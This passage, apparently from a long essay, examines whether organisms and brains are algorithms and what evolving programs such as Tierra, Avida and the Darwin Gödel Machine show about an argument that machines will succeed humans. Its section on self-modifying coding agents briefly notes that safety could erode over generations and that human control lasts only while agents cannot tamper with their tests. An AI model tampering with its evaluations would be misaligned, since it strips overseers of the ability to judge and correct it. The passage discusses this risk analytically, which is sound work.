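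The simulation claim doesn't depend on who is right about programmes. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated the whole life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, by linking 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and using energy. The simulation predicts some of what the cell does, but the execution claim needs different evidence, such as the ribosome's steps or the operon's switch. Biologists have that evidence for particular processes inside cells, but not for development as a whole.

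### The threshold neuron

The case for brains began in 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a drastically simplified neuron. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, give its formula as

Sᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t) − θᵢ)

Each neuron's state S is 1 if it is firing and 0 if it is not. Neuron i multiplies the state of each neuron j that feeds into it by a weight w, which is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. It then adds up the products and subtracts its threshold θ. The function σ is 1 if the difference is positive and 0 otherwise, so the neuron fires at the next time step only if its total input exceeds its threshold.

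Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with weight 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it acts as an AND gate, firing only when both inputs are active, because 1 + 1 = 2 is over the threshold and 1 is not. With a threshold of 0.5, one active input is enough, so it acts as an OR gate. The same formula covers the *lac* operon if lactose has weight 1, glucose has weight −1 and the threshold is 0.5. Solé and Seoane point out that networks of genes typically respond by thresholds too, although their molecules are quite different from those in neurons.

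No single unit can fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Each input would have to exceed the threshold alone, so the two together would exceed it as well. Three units can do it if one computes OR, one computes AND, and the last follows the operon's rule, firing when the OR unit is active and the AND unit is not. McCulloch and Pitts showed that such units can be combined into any logical circuit made of on-off elements, so networks of simplified neurons could do the logical operations of a computer. Experiments are needed to determine whether real neurons work this way.

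### What would it take to show that a brain runs an algorithm?

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard framework for this question in *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, using a cash register as one example. The computational level covers what the register computes, the sum of the prices, and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or transistors that run the procedure. Two registers can give identical totals while one adds in decimal and the other in binary, so matching outputs do not prove that two systems run the same algorithm.

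Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, gives the clearest example of evidence at the algorithmic level. In the 1980s Richard Sutton, whom section 1 mentioned as welcoming succession, and his colleague Andrew Barto developed a way for programs to learn from the difference between the reward they expect and the reward they get. In a simplified version,

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

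where α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, the reward is always 1 and the learner starts by expecting nothing, then the error is 1 on the first trial, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. After 22 rewards it has fallen below 0.1. In the full version, the error also moves back in time to the earliest signal that predicts the reward.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this scheme fit well with recordings Schultz had made from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the experimenters then withheld the juice, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The neurons therefore tracked an intermediate quantity in the calculation, which an observer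 could not have seen in the monkeys' behaviour.

Despite this correlation, the dopamine firing might be a by-product of learning rather than a cause. Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013. A rat that already expects sugar after one signal normally learns little about a second signal added later, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers used light to make the dopamine neurons fire as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal, as expected if the firing acts as the error term.

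Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2022, arguing that dopamine in mice better fits a procedure that works backward from a reward to identify its cause. The two sides disagree about which algorithm the neurons carry out, and they design experiments for which the candidate algorithms give different predictions. The claim that neurons execute an algorithm is therefore testable for this part of the brain, and it has passed some hard tests.

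Computation also helps to explain differences between species. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) sorts nervous systems into five types of computational architecture. In a nematode worm, information flows mostly one way, from the senses to the muscles. An insect's brain has loops that keep a signal active after its cause has gone, so the insect can learn links between events separated in time. On this account, brains differ widely in what they can compute, and we learn little about how a brain and a laptop compare from knowing that both run algorithms.

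### One neuron, seven layers

McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron leaves out most of what a living neuron does. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London estimated how much it leaves out. They trained artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple units with adjustable connections, to predict to the nearest millisecond when a neuron would fire.

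A network with a single hidden unit almost perfectly imitated an "integrate-and-fire" neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Imitating a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, one of the main types of neuron in the cortex, took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. The detailed model includes the cell's branching dendrites and has thousands of equations. Simpler networks failed to imitate it, while the seven-layer network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, which respond differently depending on the voltage around them, so neighbouring inputs affect one another.

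This result supports the simulation claim, but the network imitated a computer model of a rat's cell, not the cell itself, so it is only as faithful as that model. Nor does the result show that a neuron contains seven layers or carries out the network's steps. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) matched the same sort of detailed model with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions, by building in features such as slowly fading memory. The number of layers needed therefore depends on the kind of network as well as on the neuron.

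Farmer and Belin treated each neuron as a simple switch, so their estimate of the brain's computing power is too low if a neuron computes as much as a small network. But they reckoned that even a large error would not much delay the date when computers match the brain.

### Flies in computers

Researchers can now test the simulation claim on a small whole brain. A connectome is a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the connectome of a fruit fly's brain into a network of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. They took nearly everything in the model from the connectome and earlier measurements, and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

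They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model picked 11 types, and 10 of them worked when the researchers switched them on with light in live flies. Of the 95 types the model ruled out, four also worked. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but a guess that no type would work would have been 87% accurate, so it is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar triggered the relevant motor neuron in one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real wiring.

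In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) added the nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to a spinal cord, and connected 172,433 simulated neurons to a simulated body. They did not train the network. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas with walls. A version with scrambled wiring, but the same number of connections for each neuron, reached 18%.

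The comparison shows that the wiring matters, but it exaggerates how much of the navigation the network did. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the body accordingly. The network determined whether the odour attracted or repelled the fly, and how strongly. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the part of the brain that produces this signal, the fly reached none of three sources in a smaller arena. When they replaced the mushroom body's roughly 4,600 neurons with a fixed number, the fly reached all three every time.

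The tests of learning are more informative. Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses while the simulated fly was near the odour, as dopamine does in a real fly, and afterwards the simulated fly avoided the smell. But in the unaltered network, weakening the same synapses without the odour had nearly the same effect. Two-thirds of the neurons that encode smells were active all the time, whereas 5 to 10% respond to an odour in a living fly. Learning did not depend on the odour until the researchers cut one class of connection to 15% of its original strength. The model also omits the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave and the electrical connections between neurons.

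Behaviour can mislead even more when training is involved. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly that walked, groomed and fed (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that these movements were routines in the body model, which the brain model only switched on. Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a simulated fly body walk using a nematode worm's connectome, by training another network to connect the two. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 model and now works at Eon, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly was not "a full blown copy".

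A walking body is poor evidence for the execution claim, because a worm's brain can't be running a fly's algorithm for walking. Carboncopies proposes a stricter test, in which the simulated neurons must fire in the same patterns as those of a living fly. No whole-brain model has passed it. Engineers have moved fly connectomes onto unusual hardware, including a single reconfigurable chip in *FPGAFly* (2026). This confirms that the models are substrate-neutral but can't confirm whether the fly itself is.

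### Does everything compute?

Some philosophers doubt that the execution claim has any content. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every simple program of a certain kind. For example, a stone warming in the sun from 20 to 21, 22 and then 23 degrees can be described as running a program that alternates between two states, A and B. If "A" means "at 20 or 22 degrees" and "B" means "at 21 or 23 degrees", the stone goes through A, B, A and B. John Searle argued in 1990 that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation depends on how an observer chooses to describe things.

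If that is right, premise 2 is true but worthless, because it would put brains and computers in the same class as stones. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a program only if it would also give the right results for inputs it never received. For example, if the program should stay in state A when someone presses a key, there must be something one could do to the stone that would keep it in A. Putnam's labels don't provide this. Chalmers admitted that very simple programs without inputs remain too easy to implement, so he required that a program's state have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

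The *lac* operon passes Chalmers's test for inputs. A biologist can add glucose to a dish of bacteria that has none, and the genes will switch off as the table predicts. Steinberg's experiment tested dopamine in much the same way.

Gualtiero Piccinini adds a condition about purpose. In *Physical Computation* (2015) he argues that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process signals by a rule that depends on differences between the signals, not on what they are made of. Walls and planets have no such function. Brains count as computers on his view, but in a 2013 article he and Sonya Bahar argued that they are neither digital nor analog computers, because nerve impulses behave neither like strings of digits nor like smoothly varying quantities. This is a serious qualification to premise 2, because brains and laptops may both compute but do so in different ways.

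### Can an algorithm work out what matters?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, deny that brains, or living things in general, are fundamentally computers. They define an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a universal computer could execute. Such an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with a goal, a list of possible moves and a list of features to consider. Organisms seldom face problems like this. The relevant properties of water, for example, depend on the organism. A microscopic paramecium has to drill through it as if it were syrup, whereas a porpoise needs a streamlined body. An organism therefore has to pick out what is relevant before it can solve a problem.

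An algorithm could try to find what is relevant by searching for the most useful features. But the search would need a list of candidates and a way of scoring them. Choosing those would be a further problem with its own list of candidates, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that finding what is relevant can't be an algorithmic process. Organisms manage it because they have their own goals, which arise from the need to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, whereas machines have only the goals people give them.

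One can stop the regress without solving it. *E. coli* responds to lactose because its ancestors happened to acquire the right proteins and thrived. No bacterium searched through all the features of its surroundings, and evolution discarded many that responded to the wrong things. A program can also start with categories it did not choose and revise them by trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues themselves compare how organisms find what is relevant to natural selection. They might reply that selection needs self-maintaining organisms, as some of them have argued elsewhere. That would help explain where goals come from, but it would not prevent a machine from effectively pursuing goals it was given.

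They also concede that algorithms can mimic the process, though never completely. They therefore argue against the execution and identity claims but accept partial simulation. Their argument does not establish how much algorithms must leave out, or whether any practical task depends on it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes the opposite view in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that life and intelligence are literally computational. He builds on the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s what a machine would need to reproduce and evolve: a tape of instructions, a part that follows them to build a new machine, and a part that copies the tape for the offspring. Cells turned out to have all three. Agüera y Arcas holds that brains compute too, though with vast numbers of noisy units working at once, and that their central task is prediction.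 Programs that learn to predict text have acquired many abilities that nobody wrote into them, and he takes this as evidence that intelligence consists of this kind of prediction.

Von Neumann's design supports the execution claim for reproduction, but it has no bearing on brains. The argument from prediction works mainly at Marr's computational level. A brain and a program may both predict the next word but use different steps to do it. There is some evidence of shared steps in vision. Solé and Seoane report that after networks learned to recognise objects, the activity of some of their units correlated with that of neurons in the human visual system during the same task. This suggests that networks and brains use similar intermediate results, at least for seeing, but it isn't enough to show that a mind is nothing but computation.

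### Harari's sentence

Harari's sentence "organisms are algorithms" reads most naturally as the identity claim, which is false because organisms have weight and need food, unlike procedures. Even a perfect simulation of a stomach would not digest food. Read as the execution claim, the sentence is true of some of what organisms do, such as translating RNA into protein, and probably of how they learn from reward, but nobody has shown it for a whole organism. Read as the simulation claim, it has partial support from work on a bacterium and a fly but remains a conjecture about people. Harari presents the sentence as the doctrine of the life sciences, but the biologists Noble and Jaeger reject it.

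His conclusion about jobs still holds, because employers pay for results. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Nobody thinks Kasparov played that way, and Deep Blue did not simulate his brain. They had only the task in common, and even the simulation claim requires more than that.

The same modest assumption is enough for the succession argument. The argument requires machines to match what brains achieve in the tasks on which control of the future depends, whether or not they work like brains or are conscious. Machines might do this even if brains are proven not to be algorithms, while a proof that brains are algorithms would still leave open whether anyone can build such machines.

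## What has happened when computer programs evolve?

If selection is substrate-neutral, programs that copy themselves with heritable errors should evolve much as bacteria do. Researchers have tried this many times since about 1990, and the programs do evolve. What they evolve into depends heavily on the environment the researchers build.

### Tierra

The best-known early case is Tierra (Spanish for Earth), a world that the biologist Thomas Ray created in a computer's memory and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray set aside room for 60,000 instructions and put in one program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself. Processor time served as energy and memory as living space. Whenever programs filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone. To create variation, the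 system flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions the programs copied, and also flipped bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate.

Random changes nearly always break ordinary machine code, as Farmer and Belin had warned. Ray therefore invented a language with only 32 instructions. A program in this language finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, so it doesn't need an exact address. The language ran only on a simulated computer, so the programs were data to the real machine and could not spread as viruses.

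Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changes the first pattern into the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces a child of that size. The child has no copying routine, but programs in Tierra can run each other's code, so it uses a neighbour's. Because it is shorter, it reproduces faster than its host. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, and their numbers fall until the hosts recover.

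Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. In another line, a parasite that used its host's copying routine ended up copying the host. Hosts of this kind drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions that exploited them. Ray had not planned any of these relationships.

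He also tested how parasites affect competition. With mutation switched off, he put 20 sizes of host together, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one parasite to the same mixture, 15 sizes of host remained after 35 million. This is a small counterexample to step 5 of the succession argument, since the stronger competitors no longer displaced most of the others.

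In Tierra, Ray did not specify what the programs should do, but he set the rule for sharing processor time among them. Equal shares favoured short programs. The smallest that evolved had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. When Ray made the rule favour large programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and then stopped growing. Selection was automatic, but one number Ray chose largely determined whether programs became shorter or longer.

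### Avida

The parasites in Tierra evolved to do less work, which left open whether programs could evolve a difficult skill. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this with similar software called Avida. Each population had 3,600 programs and started from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform logic operations.

The most difficult task was to compute a function called EQU. A program had to read two strings of 32 bits and output a 1 wherever they agreed and a 0 wherever they differed. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five NAND instructions, together with instructions to move the data. As a reward, the researchers multiplied a program's processor time by 32 for EQU and by 2 to 16 for each of eight simpler functions.

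EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although these populations produced an average of 21.5 million variants, compared with 12.2 million in the first 50. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, so neither group could have searched more than a tiny fraction. When only EQU is rewarded, the task resembles the parity functions that Valiant proved unevolvable, because programs that almost compute EQU get no reward.

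The researchers also withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in every combination. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34%, and the difference from the 46% seen with all the rewards in place could be due to chance. The programs therefore needed rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular ones.

The programs did not always improve from one step to the next. In the population that the researchers traced in detail, the function EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step. The mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

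Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good defence of Darwin, but it gives less support to the idea that machines will evolve great abilities unaided, because people chose the rewards in Avida.

### Copying from random code

Ray and Lenski began with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether copying could arise without such a program. They started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands. In each round the system paired strings at random, joined each pair, ran the result as one program that could overwrite either half, and then separated the halves. The system didn't score the strings or give them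 tasks.

Self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and only 3 of 1,000 runs had one in the first 128 rounds. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other, not because of lucky starting strings or mutations. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, but even a variant in which a copier needs only 25 bytes produced none.

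Two years later, some of the same Google researchers revised the explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a copier before it spreads. The test runs a program beside random strings through five rounds of copying and checks whether at least 48 of the program's 64 bytes reliably reappear in the same places. This let them compare the original system with generating programs at random.

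| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a copier appears |
|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
| Random, with about half the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between the two halves of a joined pair. Interaction therefore works better than plain random bytes but worse than random bytes in better proportions. A copier still needs to interact with other programs to spread.

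Natural selection can't explain the first copier, because selection requires copying. In this system, whether one appears depends on luck and on how short a copier the language allows. The programs in both experiments only need to copy 64 bytes inside a computer that people built and supply with electricity. This falls far short of the complete self-copying that Bodmer thought succession would require.

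### Breeding programs for a purpose

Engineers have used selection to solve problems since the 1960s, usually by changing candidate solutions at random and keeping the best. Language models now offer a better source of variation, because they can propose changes to a program that have a fair chance of working. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to a method for computing on encrypted data, describes the following loop:

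1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate.
2. The system takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

To preserve variety, the system can keep several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

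DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. It also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, though outsiders can't easily check that figure. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source rival matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, which is some evidence that the approach works outside Google.

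*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop as mimicking natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function. But designing the evaluator can take a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A cattle breeder who selects for milk yield has a similar problem if the highest-yielding cows turn out to be lame.

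### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve evolves solutions to a problem, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the agent that writes the code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

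Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that provides its tools and controls how it works. Only the ordinary code changes. The system begins with one agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent examines records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a child. The child then attempts ten programming tasks. The system discards children that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive. It then tests promising agents on more tasks.

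After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had acquired more precise editing tools, and it made several attempts and chose among them. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot score had risen more during the search, from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided selection. Nearly a third of that improvement disappeared on the full benchmark, probably because picking the best of many agents favors those that happen to suit the chosen tasks. Most of the gain still seems to be real. When the researchers put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the first and best SWE-bench agents, the first scored 19% and the best scored 59.5%.

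Two comparisons suggest that rewriting by modified agents and keeping an archive both mattered. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent did all the rewriting, and the system also made less progress when it kept only the latest agent. As with EQU in Avida, the best agent's ancestry included two steps at which performance fell. Unlike Avida's mutations, the changes were deliberate responses to past failures. Farmer and Belin predicted this partly Lamarckian kind of evolution in 1990.

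Researchers disagree about how close the Darwin Gödel Machine is to evolution in the wild. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem in which selection arises without human direction. According to the philosopher Maarten Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they count the Darwin Gödel Machine among the techniques that are "edging closer" to such an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that scores on them largely determine which agents reproduce.

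The design of the system supports him. Agents can't change the rule for choosing parents, and the rule makes an agent less likely to reproduce the more children it has, a handicap that natural selection doesn't impose. But choosing the test doesn't give people control over everything that evolves. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses a property people care about, such as safety, that property could get worse over successive generations. They ran their agents in isolation and found no harmful behaviour.

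More recent systems can change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another, Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. People therefore have less control over how variants arise, though they still control which ones succeed as long as they write the tests and the agents can't tamper with them.

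### Most AI does not come from selection

The language models inside AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not evolve in this way. Engineers produced them, like nearly all leading AI systems, mainly by gradient descent. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the error in the model's output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and then adjusts all the weights at once:

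new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts 2 × w when the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6. A second step takes it to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3.

Selection could also solve this problem, by trying random values of w and keeping the best. But in a model with n weights, a small random step typically moves only about 1/√n as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length. With a billion weights, that is about 1/30,000 as far, and half of all random steps go the wrong way. Calculating every slope takes only a few times as much computing as running the model once, so gradient descent needs much less computing than selection.

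Selection needs gradual improvements to act on. An edit to a program may fix it or break it, with no partial improvement to measure, so selection is more useful where progress can be measured in small steps.

Gradient descent can resemble selection, since both keep what reduces error or raises a score. In some training, a model writes several answers to a question, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. But the answers don't copy themselves, and training changes one set of weights instead of choosing among competing sets, so it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. It also doesn't reward a model for leaving copies. Selection can still occur among models, if companies or users keep some and abandon others.

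### Growth that levels off

Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Researchers call this goal open-endedness, meaning that a process keeps producing novelty without limit. No artificial system has yet shown open-ended growth in complexity comparable to that of life on Earth.

In Tierra's longest runs, with rules that favoured neither large nor small programs, program lengths stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million instructions of running time. They then jumped to between 400 and 800, and Ray never saw these communities settle at substantially larger sizes. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, but longer programs are not necessarily more complex. Avida gives a program no further rewards for new functions once it can perform all nine. The random strings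 of *Computational Life* kept changing after copiers took over, but the long-lasting result was competition among fairly similar copiers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and its score can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues note that its fixed language model also limits what it can achieve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* uses "fully open-ended" to describe how much of itself the Hyperagents system can rewrite. Showing that a system's abilities keep growing would take a much longer record of new ones.

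These failures don't prove that open-ended evolution is impossible in a computer, because the experiments may have been too small or their worlds too simple. Tierra's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions, enough for about 3.5 million copies of the ancestor, while a single flask of bacteria can produce far more offspring overnight. But no experiment yet supports the expectation that programs left to themselves will evolve past human intelligence.

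### What our own evolution can show

Those who believe machines will succeed humans can argue that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies a selection effect that weakens this argument.

Intelligent life might evolve on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a billion billion. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so we can't tell which rate is right from the fact that it happened here alone. If the lower rate is right, engineers who copied evolution's methods would be trying to repeat an extremely unlikely event.

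Shulman and Bostrom look for ways to rescue the argument. One relies on the disputed principle that a hypothesis deserves more credence if more observers would exist were it true, which would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily. They also consider when the main steps in evolution took place, and whether similar abilities evolved more than once.

Octopuses, crows and elephants are all intelligent, and their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. In slides published by MIRI, an AI research institute, Shulman concludes that evolving from that worm to their level of intelligence was relatively easy. The last step to human intelligence may still have been very hard. The worm may also have been the unlikely step, with an unusual type of nervous system that later evolution could easily extend.

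Even if intelligence evolves easily, repeating the process could take far too much computing. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching evolution's computing power would take more than a century of progress at the rate of Moore's law. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century.

Human brains are physical systems, so intelligence can exist in a physical system. The selection effect matters only for how hard it is to find such a system by blind search, which engineers have not relied on. They trained language models by gradient descent on text that people had written, so the models started from the products of evolved minds. The models' success shows that engineers can build some intellectual abilities without repeating evolution, but it is poor evidence of how easily those abilities evolve.

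## Does competition favour intelligence, and does it favour machines?

Premise 4 is that machines have the advantage over people. It is independent of the broader claim its defenders often use to support it, that selection favours intelligence everywhere, so the cleverest competitor eventually takes over. Selection might usually favour small, stupid organisms that need few resources, and machines could still beat people at the particular things that give someone power over the future.

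### Gould's drunkard

Near the end of the *Origin*, Darwin wrote that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". Gould quotes this line in Discover's *Creating the Creators* and says this comforting view still shapes how most people understand evolution. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould (1995) flatly denies that evolution makes progress. For five-sixths of its history, life consisted only of single cells, and he thinks the most common level of complexity has never changed. Many lineages have become simpler, including tapeworms, which have no gut because their hosts digest the food.

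Still, life began with single cells and now includes elephants. Gould explains this by saying that life started about as simple as it could be, next to what he called in Scientific American a "left wall". Lineages can't become much simpler than the simplest cell, so as they vary they spread towards greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* quotes the metaphor from his book *Full House* (1996), in which a drunkard staggers at random beside the wall of a bar.

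Suppose many drunkards start at a wall. Each takes one-metre steps, towards the wall or away from it with equal probability, except that anyone at the wall has to step away. After n steps their average distance from the wall is about √(2n/π) metres, which is 8 metres after 100 steps and 80 metres after 10,000. The greatest distance any of them has reached also keeps growing. But none of them prefers a direction, and the pavement is still most crowded near the wall.

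Fossils allow a test of this model. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives. Under the drunkard model, increases and decreases in complexity should be equally likely at any time. The data fitted neither this pattern nor a steady long-term push towards complexity. In the models that fitted best, complexity hovered around one level and then shifted to another. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* does report a driven trend, but only in one group of bacteria.

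By 1996 even Gould allowed that the most complex species may tend to become more complex, as his critic Robert Wright notes in Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002). According to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, biologists commonly accept that maximum complexity has risen but disagree on why. Some think random mutations alone would spread organisms across a wider range of complexity, as in Gould's model, while others think ecosystems favour specialised parts. *Beyond the Second Law* objects that there are many ways of being complex, so no single scale can represent them all. Gould's random-walk model is probably too simple, but these studies measured skeletons and genomes, not intelligence. Even a non-random trend towards complexity in one group would be poor evidence for a ladder with humans or machines at the top.

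### The RNA that forgot how to be a virus

Selection can make an organism simpler, as Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) showed in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with chemical building blocks and the enzyme that copies the RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this until they had made 74 transfers. They gradually cut the copying time to five minutes so that the molecules copied fastest would dominate each sample.

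After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. The total amount of RNA grew 2.6 times as fast with the short molecule as with the original, and each copy needed only 17% as much material, so the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). *Viruses and Evolution* gives a larger fall, from 4,217 chemical letters to 218, but 218 is probably the length of a different molecule that the same laboratory sequenced later.

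The RNA no longer needed the virus's genes, which encoded its coat and part of the copying enzyme, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the RNA did not have to infect anything. Tierra's programs shrank to 22 instructions for much the same reason. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes another version of the RNA experiment, in which the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying. After 25 transfers the RNA had three new mutations and was more resistant to the chemical. In both versions, selection favoured whatever helped the RNA to multiply under the conditions in the tube, which did not include anything like intelligence.

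### What a brain costs

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In a 2013 study, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains. After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained ones, and the large-brained females did better in a test of telling two symbols from four. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Competition would therefore favour small brains in places where this ability doesn't help guppies survive or reproduce.

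Bacteria have no brains. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that the world's bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times the 0.06 billion tonnes in all human bodies.

### The case for intelligence

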